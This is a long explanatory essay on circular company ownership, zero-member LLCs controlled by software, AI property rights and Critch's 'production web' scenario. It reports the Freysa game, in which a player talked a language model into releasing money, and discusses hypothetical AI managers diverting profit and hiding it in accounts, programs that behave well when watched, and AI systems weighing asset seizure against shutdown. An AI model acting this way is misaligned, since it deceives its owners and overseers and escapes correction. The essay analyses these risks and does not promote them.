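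Caps on returns may even make investors less patient. Suppose a company can release a model now and be worth 100 million dollars, or spend two years making it safer and then have an even chance of being worth 300 million or nothing. An investor who owned the whole company would wait, because waiting would be worth 150 million on average. If a cap limited her to 120 million, waiting would be worth only 60 million on average, and she would release the model now.

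OpenAI's cap was also too high to affect anyone's behavior soon. *Amoral Drift* calculates that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would be $1.3 trillion. OpenAI's latest funding round valued the whole company at $1.25 trillion, so even a full 27% stake would be worth about $340 billion, roughly a quarter of the cap.

Weiss's broader doubt is that outside guardians often lack the leverage to stand up to founders and investors, or the expertise to recognize a danger. He adds that ordinary company law already lets directors put safety first if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value. Unusual structures may scare off investors and talent, so he advises regulators to look at who actually holds power.

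These objections concern how a cap changes decisions, but a cap also determines who gets the money if the company becomes enormously valuable. Suppose OpenAI's investors and employees had caps totaling $1 trillion and first claim on everything up to that amount, with the nonprofit receiving the rest. Here is how that compares with a fixed 26% stake, ignoring the Foundation's rights to further shares.

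| Value of the company (billions of dollars) | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 325 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,300 |

The 26% stake is better for the Foundation until the company is worth about 1.35 trillion dollars, and much worse if the company is worth far more. OpenAI would most likely be worth that much if AI took over a large part of the economy's paid work, which is also when people who had lost their wages would most need a charity with 4 trillion dollars.

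## Companies that own each other or themselves

The bakery and the mill that own all of each other's shares are an extreme case. Real companies that hold shares in one another nearly always have outside shareholders too, and their managers are a greater concern than their profit.

### Cross-holdings in Japan, Korea, Sweden and Germany

Two companies have a *cross-holding* when each owns shares in the other. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), which mapped the owners of multinational companies, found only 2,219 of these pairs, or 0.44% of the ownership links in its data. Companies can use cross-holdings to fend off takeovers, since a friendly company is unlikely to sell its shares to a hostile bidder.

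Japan was the main exception. For decades its manufacturers, banks, insurers and suppliers bought stakes in one another to strengthen business relationships and deter takeover bids. Nomura's *The Great Unwind* (2026) puts these stakes at half of the stock market's value in 1990 and 11% now. Nomura is a securities firm that advises on mergers, so it has an interest in this account, and other counts differ widely. NLI Research Institute, which counted only stakes that ran in both directions, found 16% in March 1999, and 41% for a broader category of "stable" holdings. Daiwa Securities found 4.9% in March 2010, according to The Japan Times (2010), but Nomura (2024) put all "strategic" holdings at 30.8% in fiscal 2023. Most of the stakes therefore seem to have run one way, for example from a bank to a manufacturer, which lengthens the chain of ownership but doesn't close it into a loop.

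Official figures in the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Summary of 2025 Shareownership Survey* (2026) avoid the problem of definition by reporting who owns Japan's listed shares.

| Percent of market value | 1990 survey | 2025 survey (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| City and regional banks | 15.7 | 1.7 |
| Business corporations | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| Trust banks, including investment funds | 9.8 | 21.8 |
| Individuals | 20.4 | 17.4 |
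| Foreigners | 4.7 | 34.7 |

The figure for business corporations is still high partly because it includes parent companies' stakes in listed subsidiaries and most of the shares that companies hold in themselves.

Banks were the first to sell their cross-held shares. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, they sold because their best customers had begun to raise money directly from investors, and because they needed the gains on their shares to cover bad loans. NLI Research Institute stopped surveying cross-holdings after *株式持ち合い状況調査 2003年度版* (2004), because so few were left that researchers couldn't tell whether a tie had ended or their data had missed it.

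In the past decade, regulators, the stock exchange and activist shareholders have pressed Japanese companies to sell their shares in each other. Japan's three big casualty insurers planned to sell about 1.37 trillion yen of such shares in the year from April 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Big Non-Life Insurers Plan to Sell Cross Shareholdings* (2025). CNA's *Activist threat pushes Japanese companies to unwind cross-shareholdings* reports that Toyota planned for banks and insurers to sell some 19 billion dollars of its shares. Nintendo announced that banks, one of which had held its shares since the 1960s, would sell 1.9 billion dollars of them, and that it would also buy back shares. Nomura notes that many companies spend the proceeds from such sales on acquisitions instead of returning them all to shareholders.

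The 2019 paper on artificial superintelligence predicted that firms owned by other firms would outgrow firms that pay households. Japan's experience since 1990 suggests otherwise, because companies there found it expensive to tie up money in one another's shares. But much of the pressure to sell those shares came from outside shareholders, and companies owned entirely by one another would have no outside shareholders.

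Korean business groups built longer loops. In the Hyundai group, the parts maker Hyundai Mobis owns a little over a fifth of Hyundai Motor, which owns about a third of Kia, which owns about a sixth of Mobis. The Chung family leads the group with small stakes of its own. Even if each company passed on everything it received, only about 1.3 cents of each dollar Kia paid in dividends would come back to Kia. Korea has banned direct cross-holdings within large groups since 1987 and new loops since 2014. Samsung removed its last loops in 2018.

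In Sweden, the bank Handelsbanken set up an investment company, Industrivärden, which became one of the bank's largest shareholders. Foundations linked to the bank, including its pension foundation, hold a large part of Industrivärden's votes. Some of the money therefore goes to retired bank employees. In Germany, the insurers Allianz and Munich Re each owned about a quarter of the other around 2000. They reduced these stakes after a 2002 tax reform let companies sell shares in other companies almost tax-free.

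### What a company can do with its own shares

A company that buys back its shares can cancel them or keep them. Those it keeps are called treasury shares, and in most countries they carry no votes and receive no dividends. If the baker's company has 100 shares and buys back 10, each of the other 90 becomes a claim on one ninetieth of the profit. Japanese listed companies hold 4.4% of the market's value in their own shares, and this takes nothing away from the other shareholders.

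Germany's *Stock Corporation Act* (1965) generally limits a stock corporation, the form the country's large listed companies use, to holding 10% of its own share capital. The act counts shares that a controlled company holds in its parent as the parent's own, so a company cannot avoid the limit by having a subsidiary buy its shares. If two companies each hold a majority of the other, the act classes each as both controlling and controlled. If the bakery and the mill were German stock corporations that owned all of each other, neither could vote its shares or collect dividends on them, and the 10% limit would require them to sell shares.

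The law also restricts smaller cross-holdings. In Germany, when two companies each own more than a quarter of the other, they generally can't use the votes above that quarter. In a listed company, they can't use any of their votes to elect the supervisory board. In Japan, a company can't vote its shares in another company that holds a quarter or more of the first company's votes. These rules work well against pairs of companies with large stakes but do little about twenty friendly companies that each own 2%, which is closer to how Japanese managers protected themselves.

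### The German company with no shareholder left

The GmbH, Germany's usual form for small and medium-sized companies, has no 10% limit on holding its own shares. It may buy them out of spare reserves if the shareholders have fully paid for them. German lawyers have therefore long asked what happens if it acquires the last one. They call the result a *Keinmann-GmbH*, a "no-man company".

Companies with no owner other than themselves are mostly theoretical, but *GmbH‐Gesetz* (Scholz 2018), a commentary on the German law on limited liability companies, describes several ways one could arise. The sole shareholder might sell all her shares to the company or leave them to it in her will. The company might also seize the shares of an owner who failed to pay for them, or cancel every share.

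In the early 20th century the commentator Max Hachenburg thought that a company owning all its own shares could last, much as a foundation does. Most later writers disagree. A company cannot vote its own shares, so nobody could appoint new managers, change the articles or decide to close the business. The central objection in Scholz is that, if such companies were allowed, owners could create what amounts to a private foundation without the safeguards of foundation law, such as official approval of its purpose.

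Lawyers still disagree about how to get rid of a company that owns all its own shares. Scholz would treat a contract to buy the last share as void, so that the seller stays the owner, but other commentators accept the purchase. If the shares reach the company by operation of law, for example through a will, one camp thinks the company dissolves at once, while another gives the managers a short time to sell at least one share. Scholz prefers immediate dissolution because the law doesn't indicate how long the managers should have. An Austrian supreme court decision of 1998 and a Hamburg decision of 2001 seem more lenient where the company has seized its only share. Dissolution also raises the question of who should receive the remaining assets, which normally go to the shareholders.

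German law does allow one kind of circular ownership, in which a limited partnership owns all the shares in the GmbH that serves as its managing partner. Scholz distinguishes this from the no-man company because the partnership has other partners with their own interests, often the family that runs the business. The arrangement is acceptable because these partners are outside the circle and have a claim on the business.

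### How to trace profit through a loop

That distinction also has a mathematical form. A company's ultimate human share is the part that people hold directly, plus each part that another company holds multiplied by that company's own human share:

hⱼ = pⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢⱼ hᵢ

Here hⱼ is the human share of company j, pⱼ is the fraction of it that people hold, and aᵢⱼ is the fraction that company i holds. With the h's and p's written as rows and the a's as a square table A, this becomes

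h = p + hA, so h = p(I − A)⁻¹ = p + pA + pA² + …

where I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term, p, is what people receive directly. The next is what they receive after the money has passed through one other company, then through two, and so on.

Economists already used the same inverse in *input-output accounting*, Wassily Leontief's method for tracing how industries supply each other. Making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel, so the coal needed for a ton of steel is also the sum of an endless series. David Ellerman applied the method to company ownership in 1991, and *Keiretsu, Proportional Representation, and Input-Output Theory* (2024) sets out the argument. If companies pass on all the dividends they receive, outside shareholders receive exactly as much in total as the companies earned and paid out from their own operations. Cross-holdings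 change which outsiders get the money but not the total. *Common‐Ownership Versus Cross‐Ownership* (Huse, 2024) also argues that cross-holdings redistribute ultimate ownership.

In this example, the bakery and the mill each earn 60,000 dollars a year from their own businesses and, for now, pay out everything they earn or receive.

**People hold 50% of each company, and the other company holds 50%.** The share h of profit that eventually reaches people is the same for both companies, so h = 0.5 + 0.5h, which gives h = 1. People receive half of the profit in the first round of dividends, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and eventually all of it. Each company declares 120,000 dollars of dividends, made up of its own 60,000 profit and 60,000 received from the other company, and people receive 60,000 from each. The declared dividends therefore add up to twice the companies' combined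 profit.

If people hold 30% of each company, a fund that never pays anybody holds 20%, and the other company holds 50%, then the share of profit that reaches people is h = 0.3 + 0.5h, so h = 0.6. People receive 36,000 dollars from each company and the fund keeps 24,000. The cross-ownership doesn't affect this split, which depends only on how the outside half is divided, 30 to 20.

**Each company holds all of the other.** The equation becomes h = h, which is true for any number, so it doesn't determine the human share. The dividends don't work out either, because the bakery would have to pay 60,000 dollars more than the mill, and the mill 60,000 dollars more than the bakery. In practice the companies would have to keep their profit. No person has a claim on either company, so nothing reaches people as owners, even if the companies keep passing money to each other.

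*Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) states that the calculation works if every loop contains at least one company with some outside owner, and that real ownership networks always meet this condition. The same formula covers treasury shares. If a company holds 10% of itself and people hold the rest, the human share h satisfies h = 0.9 + 0.1h, so it is again 100%. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses this kind of calculation to study takeovers. It gives a similar example in which a person's full stake in a company is larger than her direct holding because the company owns part of itself.

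If people held 1% of the bakery and 1% of the mill, and the companies held the remaining 99% of each other, the human share h of each company would still be 100%, since h = 0.01 + 0.99h. If people sold their 1% stakes to the companies, the human share would fall to zero.

### Votes don't follow the money

If two companies each owned 99% of the other, the people who held the remaining 1% of each would be entitled to all the profit but would have almost no say in how it was earned. Leaving aside legal limits on voting, each company's board would cast 99% of the votes at the other's meetings.

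The keiretsu chapter has a less extreme example, in which a financier owns 51% of the first of five companies. The first company owns 51% of the second, those two together own 51% of the third, and so on. The other four companies hold the remaining 49% of the first. If every board casts all its votes as one block, the financier controls all five. But his ultimate share of the profit falls from 62% at the first company to 18% at the fifth, and would average 31% if the five companies earned the same. If each board instead split its votes in the same proportions as its own shareholders had voted, he would control only the first company.

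Boards don't normally split their votes like this. According to the chapter, companies that mostly own one another are more likely to come under the control of their senior managers and bankers. Critics of Japanese cross-holdings complain about this kind of control. The human share measures only what happens to profit after a company distributes it, not how much protected managers will distribute or how much they will first spend on themselves or on unprofitable projects.

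Cross-holdings can also hurt customers. A company that owns part of a rival loses some of its share of the rival's profit when it takes the rival's business, so it has less reason to cut prices. Dietzenbacher, Smid and Volkerink, in *Horizontal Integration in the Dutch Financial Sector*, estimated that shareholdings between Dutch financial firms raised the margin between price and cost by 2% if the firms competed on price, and by 13% if they competed on quantity. These estimates come from a model and depend heavily on its assumption about how the firms compete.

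### When each company keeps part of the profit

In the examples so far, every company pays out all its money at once. Real companies keep some, and in an ownership loop they may keep part of the same dollar several times as it circulates. The table shows the fraction of a year's profit that reaches people that year, assuming the dividends finish circulating within the year.

| Part of its income that each company pays out | People own everything directly | People 50%, other company 50% | People 30%, fund 20%, other company 50% |
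|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 11% |

In the middle row, each company takes in 80,000 dollars, including 20,000 from the other, and keeps 40,000. Companies may also pay a little tax each time a dividend passes between them. An American company that owns less than a fifth of another generally pays about 10.5% federal tax on the dividends it receives.

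Companies that own each other can be slow to pay people even if they eventually pay out all their profit. Suppose people held 1% of each of two companies that owned the rest of each other, and each company passed on its dividends from the other only once a year. It would take 69 years for half of this year's profit to reach people. By Miller and Modigliani's reasoning, the human owners would lose nothing in present value if the companies earned a normal return in the meantime. But they would have to trust managers with the money for most of a lifetime.

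The fund in the second example does more lasting damage to people's claim. It might be a foundation with no human purpose, or an AI system that owns shares. Suppose it spends its dividends on buying more shares from people, and the two companies pay out 4% of their value each year while that value stays the same. The fund's part of the outside shares then grows by 4% a year, from 40% to all of them in a little over 23 years. Until then people would receive all the cash, some as dividends and the rest as payment for their shares, but afterwards they would receive none.

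## Companies without members and software that holds money

Most German lawyers think a company must close once it owns all of its own shares. Several American states have looser rules for the *limited liability company*, or LLC, a common form for small businesses. An LLC's owners are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that these rules already allow a company to continue without members and follow instructions from software. Such a company, a *zero-member LLC*, could buy a house, sign a contract or sue somebody.

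### Four steps to a company with no members

An employment contract can tie a worker's pay to inflation, and the employer then owes whatever the official figure implies. In the same way, an operating agreement can oblige a company to do whatever a program decides. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, puts the point generally: an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can observe. A founder who wants to use this takes four steps:

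1. She sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as a particular program determines.
3. She transfers the program, and any equipment it runs on, to the LLC.
4. She withdraws.

After the founder leaves, no person or other company has any power inside the LLC. The program that runs it can be simple. One of Bayern's examples is an online service that brokers cloud storage in exchange for cryptocurrency. The LLC would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses it by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before she leaves. The state could still regulate the company, sue it or try to dissolve it.

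In a company without members, the operating agreement determines who gets the money. Suppose the baker moves her cake-ordering software into such a company, and the company clears 20,000 dollars a year. Before leaving, she could write the agreement so that the money goes to her grandchildren, to school meals or to more servers for the software, so people might receive all of the profit or none of it. Bayern points out that the company could have beneficiaries who act like shareholders but have no vote, and that North Carolina law already distinguishes a member from an "economic interest owner". If the software stopped paying the grandchildren, they would have to go to court, because they couldn't replace it.

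### Would a court allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued, in blog posts and in the Nevada Law Journal, that the company wouldn't survive the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", which he reads to mean that an LLC with no members is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another part of the same statute gives an LLC that has lost its last member 180 days to find a new one, or whatever other period its operating agreement sets.

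The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state laws, has a similar rule. A company must dissolve after 90 days without members, but this rule isn't on the act's list of those that an operating agreement can't change. In Virginia, people can form an LLC before it has any members, and the statute sets no default deadline for finding one. Such provisions had a modest purpose, which was to let people form companies in advance and keep them until they are ready to use them.

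Bayern seems to be right that the statutes allow a company to have no members for a while. It is harder to predict whether judges would let a gap meant for finding a new member last forever, and Scherer thinks they would call the result absurd. Bayern answers with the example of a robot's LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors find out who owns it. It isn't clear who has been wronged, or why the seller should get the house back.

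The example shows that undoing the sale would be unfair, but a court that dissolved the LLC wouldn't have to undo it. Dissolving a company normally means selling what it owns, paying its debts and giving the rest to its members. The difficulty is that this company has no members to receive the 390,000 dollars. Bayern adds that dissolution only begins the process of closing a company, which can take years, and that an algorithm could run the company in the meantime.

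History also supports his argument. American lawyers once doubted that one person could own a whole company, and a 1938 article found almost no authority for it in the wording of the statutes. Such companies are now routine. His argument also has to hold in only one state, because American courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to its internal affairs.

### Members who can't do anything

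If the law did require members, Bayern describes a variant that supplies them. The founder creates two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that puts software in control, makes each company a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC then has a member, but no person owns any part of either, so no one can receive their profit as an owner. American corporate law prevents a company from voting its own shares through another company it controls. LLC statutes usually contain no such rule, and it wouldn't matter here because the operating agreements determine the decisions, so neither company needs to vote.

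Another variant has human members but leaves them powerless. The founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, and the operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. She pays 20 of them a little more to promise always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 yes votes, so the software stays in charge. Four friends who like the project could get much the same result by requiring unanimous consent for any change.

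On paper, the second company belongs entirely to people. A rule that every company must have human members would therefore do little to ensure that profit reaches people, unless the members could also change the agreement or demand a payout. Bayern notes that a founder could also lie about who the members are, since operating agreements are private.

### LoPucki's warning and the European rules

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepts much of this reading of the law and finds it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he argues that companies controlled by software would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish helps most. A company's legal identity would also help the software hide what it is while it trades and builds up wealth. He doubts that any one government could stop this, because American states don't know who controls the companies they charter, they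 compete to charter them, and a company can move to another state or country fairly easily.

Bayern defers the policy question but says a company with no members is still subject to regulation and lawsuits. That reply is weaker if the company can hide. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, thinks newer rules requiring companies to report their human owners, including the American Corporate Transparency Act, have partly addressed LoPucki's concerns. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting under that act, so a zero-member LLC formed in Wyoming would no longer have to explain to the federal government why it had no owner.

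European law generally leaves less room. Bayern, Burri and colleagues examine the German, Swiss and British rules in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*. They argue that there is much less reason for the German worry about who would make decisions in a company without members if software makes them. Even so, a German GmbH must have a human managing director. A British company must have at least one human director, and a Swiss company must have someone living in Switzerland who can act for it. If a Swiss company lacks a body that the law requires, a creditor can ask a court to appoint someone or to dissolve the company.

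These rules ensure that a person signs the documents, though that person might sign whatever the software proposes. They put somebody within reach of a court, which answers part of LoPucki's worry, but they don't give anyone a claim on the profit.

### What lawmakers have done

Some American states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person:

- **Idaho** enacted a law in 2022 under which AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, "shall not be granted personhood".
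- **North Dakota** changed its general definition of a person in 2023 so that it excludes AI but still includes organizations.
- **Utah** barred government bodies in 2024 from granting legal personhood to AI or recognizing it.

None of these laws clearly prevents a zero-member LLC. In Bayern's scheme, the legal person is the company, which owns the software and follows its instructions. In North Dakota such a company would presumably count as an organization, and therefore as a person.

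Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closer to the problem. Introduced in September 2025 and sent to the House technology committee, it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or financial accounts or serving as a director, officer or manager of a company. The people who own or use an AI system would be responsible for harm it caused. If the bill isn't enacted, it will lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026. Its ban on AI managers would probably cover an LLC whose operating agreement hands every decision to a program, at least if the LLC were formed in Ohio. The founder could form the company in another state instead.

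Other laws let software help run organizations. A *decentralized autonomous organization*, or DAO, is a group that pools money and makes decisions through *smart contracts*. These are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. A 2021 Wyoming law let a DAO register as an LLC and choose to be "algorithmically managed", but only if somebody could update the smart contracts. A DAO that did nothing for a year would dissolve. Since 2024 Wyoming has also offered DAOs a nonprofit form, which needs at least 100 members and may pay them for work but not distribute profit. Utah's DAO law took effect in the same year as its ban on AI personhood.

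The two sets of laws fit together better than they seem to, because the DAO laws assume that a group of people stands behind the software. Groups that don't register can still be sued. In 2023 a federal court in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform, and ordered it to pay about 640,000 dollars. American regulators had sued it as an unincorporated association, and its members' votes helped to show that it was one. A program with no members would be harder to fit into that category.

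### Three programs with money

Programs have already handled money of their own, in a loose sense. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey set up on the social network X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October someone created a cryptocurrency based on the bot's jokes, the bot promoted it, and the tokens people sent to its wallet were soon worth more than $1 million.

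In Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, the developers put a language model in charge of a pot of cryptocurrency and instructed it never to hand the money over. Players paid a rising fee for each message they sent the model, and most of each fee went into the pot. On the 482nd attempt, a player won about 47,000 dollars by telling the model that its function for sending money out was for receiving it.

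In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices. It gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and sold metal cubes for less than it paid. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

| | Truth Terminal | Freysa | Claude's shop |
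|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the money | gifts from an investor and token traders | players' fees | the experiment's budget and sales |
| Legal holder | most likely Ayrey | unclear | the companies running the test |
| Who could take money out | Ayrey, who controlled the wallet | by design, only the program | the companies' staff |
| Where it went | mostly stayed in tokens, which later lost most of their value | the winning player | snacks, drinks and metal cubes |

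Two of the three fit a remark in *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) that today's AI agents depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. Ayrey could overrule whatever Truth Terminal wrote about its plans for the money. He has spoken of moving its assets into a nonprofit that would look after them for the bot. That would make them more like the assets of an enterprise foundation, with a purpose written by a person.

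Freysa came closer to holding money, since its developers designed the game so that only the program could release the pot. On a blockchain, whoever controls the key can spend the funds without asking a bank or a court, so this power is close to ownership in practice, though not in law. Xu proposes building on this with an AI agent that would create its own key, which needs nobody's permission, earn cryptocurrency by doing small jobs, and buy electricity and computing with it. No person would have a claim on what was left. Freysa also shows a weakness in the plan, because strangers could persuade such an agent to give its money away.

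### Software whose owner nobody can find

If an agent like that did keep its money, somebody would eventually want to tax it. Frank Fagan discusses this problem in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*. Suppose a company's software prepares tax returns for 50 dollars each, at a cost of 40. The company pays the 21% federal tax on its 10 dollars of profit and keeps 7.90. An identical program that no tax office can connect to an owner could charge 47.90 dollars, pay no tax, and also keep 7.90. If customers don't care who owns the program, they will move to the cheaper one. Fagan expects that untaxed services could push out taxed ones this way.

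The economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument Fagan discusses, described how people might be tempted to program an AI to work for them, renounce ownership, and keep using its services tax-free. He also thought that when one AI agent creates another without instructions, nobody owns the new one.

Fagan disagrees, and uses the doctrine of *accession*, under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. In his example, a company builds an AI that finds useful gaps between existing patents. The AI then secretly sets up a second business, which sells medical software using those discoveries and keeps the profit. Fagan would give that business and all its profit to the company. Splitting the profit would leave the company with less reason to build such tools. The rule would also return the residual claim to people, as long as the company had human shareholders.

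Accession doesn't work when nobody can tell where the software came from. The software might have got lost, another program might have created it without leaving a trace, or its maker might have hidden the connection. If it sits on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would give it to that firm. If it runs in the cloud, the hosting company has no special control over it, and he would apply *first possession*, the rule by which a hunter owns the wild animal she catches. The software would belong to whoever first gained decrypted access to it, which is easy to check. Hacking laws would have to change to allow this.

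Nobody would have a financial reason to capture an ownerless program if breaking into it cost more than the program was worth to its new owner. If breaking in would cost 50,000 dollars and the program would be worth 30,000, a bounty of a little over 20,000 dollars would make the capture worthwhile, and a government should pay it if the program does more harm than that. Fagan opposes a rule that ownerless AI automatically belongs to the government, because the government wouldn't control the program until somebody caught it and, with no rivals, would have little reason to hurry.

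The tax advantage in this argument comes from being hard to find. Corporations pay tax on their profit whoever holds the shares, and a state could tax a registered zero-member LLC in the same way. An AI that seems to have no owner might also be secretly sending its profit to the person who made it, who would then be evading tax in the ordinary way.

First possession would give the software a human owner again, although the new owners would mostly be people who are good at breaking encryption, or investors who hired them. The rule also works only if someone can catch the software. Fagan describes malicious programs that imitate ordinary users, rewrite their own code and behave well when somebody is watching. A program with those skills and enough money could make capturing it cost far more than any sensible bounty.

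### A company that AI runs and people own

*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, which would have an owner registered at the start so that nobody has to search for one later. The paper begins with a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Months later the FBI arrives because one of these programs used a defense contractor's network. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can work out which was responsible.

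If the assistant worked through an A-corp, a victim could sue the company and trace it to its human owners. The owners would be listed on a public register, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was recorded there. The company would act through a digital certificate. An AI manager would hold the master key and could give other programs limited permissions, such as the right to spend up to 100 dollars. Anything a program did with the certificate would count as the company's own act.

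The owners could normally lose only what they had put in. A court could make them pay more if they had given the company too little money for its risks, mixed its funds with their own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

*How to Count AIs* also predicts that A-corps would discipline the AI systems that run them, without anyone having to decide whether those systems are conscious. An AI system needs money and computing for almost any goal, so a manager that might lose them in a lawsuit has a reason to obey the law. It also has a reason to give power only to programs that share its goals, since the law would offer it no remedy if another program misused the company's certificate. A-corps with careless managers would lose their money and disappear.

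This mechanism is hard to reconcile with human ownership, because the more the incentive relies on the AI's own goals, the less of the profit goes to the human owner. The manager tries to avoid losing the company's money because it can use that money for its own goals. Suppose the baker's A-corp earns 100,000 dollars a year. If she takes all of it as a dividend, the AI manager has little to lose from a lawsuit. If she leaves 40,000 in the company for the manager to spend as it likes, the manager has a reason to be careful, but she doesn't receive the 40,000.

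The baker might not know how much she was giving up, because the AI manager could record its own projects as computing costs. A human manager can similarly enjoy a grand office at the shareholders' expense, but the AI would have the added advantage that the baker might not understand the accounts. It could also behave perfectly for years while the company was small, then divert the money once there was enough to be worth taking. The manager would hold the key needed to move the profit, even though the baker had the legal right to it.

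Brensing proposes that an AI system run an operating company with a fixed, limited purpose, under a holding company that people control. These people could inspect the operating company and reverse the arrangement. A pilot with limited companies in the European Union is under development. The structure would give the owners more power than just being named on a register, if they used it. As in an ordinary corporate group, though, the parent company's directors may not look closely at a subsidiary that is doing well.

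### Letting AI systems own property themselves

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, who wrote *How to Count AIs* with Yonathan Arbel, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposing that advanced AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Their main reason is human safety. An AI system with its own goals has little to lose by turning on people who may shut it down or retrain it at any moment, and people who know this have a reason to shut it down first.

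Invented figures illustrate the argument. Suppose an AI system could try to seize assets worth 300 million dollars to it, with an even chance of success, and would lose everything if it failed. The attempt is worth 150 million on average. If the system can own nothing and expects people to replace it soon, peace is worth almost nothing to it, so it does better to try. Now suppose it can keep its earnings of 10 million a year for as long as it behaves. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth 200 million, so peace is the better choice. Goldstein and Salib prefer economic rights to a simple promise not to harm the AI because people would also gain from the trade, which gives them their own reason to keep the bargain.

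The main objection is that rights of this kind would be least reliable with the most capable systems, unless trade with people became more valuable as the systems improved. In the same example, if the system's chance of success rises to 80%, the attempt is worth 240 million and the income no longer deters the system. The AI might also raise its chances by spending the money it had earned on computing, lobbyists or security guards.

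Even if nobody ever attacks, AI owners that saved more than people would gradually come to own more and more, as Korinek pointed out. *How to Count AIs* lists a slow loss of human influence as an objection that even the A-corp has to answer. Property rights also need a definite holder. If an AI with 10 million dollars copies itself a thousand times, the law has to decide whether one copy owns the money or all of them do, and a promise made to one may mean nothing to the others.

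In an A-corp, the baker could sue for the profit, dismiss the AI manager or close the company, if she noticed in time that something was wrong. If the software owned the bakery, she would have no claim on its profit. She could get some of the money only by selling something to the software or through taxes that the government spent on people. Taxing the software would at least be easier than taxing a hidden program, because an owner with legal rights has a reason to register what it owns.

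## The production web: firms that reinvest everything

If software owned the baker's shops, it might reinvest every dollar of profit in them. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues that firms like that would outcompete firms that still pay profits to people. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, imagines a similar competition, in which companies that people own on paper gradually stop doing anything for them. Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, questioned Critch's story at length, and much of their disagreement is about how much it costs a firm to serve its owners.

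### Pueyo's equation

Pueyo assumes that competition favors firms that grow quickly, and that firms grow mainly out of the profit they keep. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* he writes the retained earnings of all firms together as

RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is the value of what firms produce in a year from natural resources R, labor L and capital K, which includes intelligent machines. Firms pay wages at the rate w out of F. For each unit of capital, they pay households i in dividends and interest and lose δ to wear. Net taxes are g.

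Suppose firms produce goods worth 1,000. They pay 600 in wages, 150 in dividends and interest to households, and 50 in taxes, and lose 150 to wear and tear. That leaves 50 to reinvest. If they paid no dividends or interest, they would have 200 to reinvest and could expand four times as fast.

In Pueyo's thought experiment, governments leave markets alone, technology is about as good as it can get, and AI systems do exactly what their firms need. Selection among firms then shrinks most of the deductions from what they can reinvest. Wages fall to the minimum that keeps people alive and working, or to nothing if machines do the work. Payments to households fall to zero as ownerless firms, and firms owned by other firms, take over. Since people have almost nothing to spend, firms sell mostly to one another, and the economy keeps building equipment that builds more equipment. Pueyo doesn't expect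 the rich to escape this outcome. He calls the role of people who draw profit from such firms "parasitic" and thinks competition would make it unstable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that in an enormously rich economy even a tiny share would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that growth might come mostly from things like online services while food stayed scarce and became more expensive, so a tiny share would buy very little.

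The equation alone can't establish Pueyo's conclusion, because it is an accounting identity that holds in any economy and doesn't show how much faster a firm that pays nothing would grow than one that pays. Households in the example that lost 150 of income would also buy less, so firms would keep 200 only if they bought more from one another. Pueyo accepts that it isn't clear whether firms that each maximize their own growth would produce the fastest growth overall.

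### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that begins with software that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The software works so well that it replaces many managers and some chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading with one another, and some of them can build almost anything with robots. Together they form a "production web" that could run without outside supplies. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, with generous retirement packages.

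For a while people do very well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices, and step 2 of the optimist's argument seems to hold. But the software pursues whatever goals its training happened to give it, roughly "maximize production". The companies trade too fast for banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose track of them. The human directors still on the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the companies and can't stop them. The web eventually ruins the farmland, water and air that people need and machines don't.

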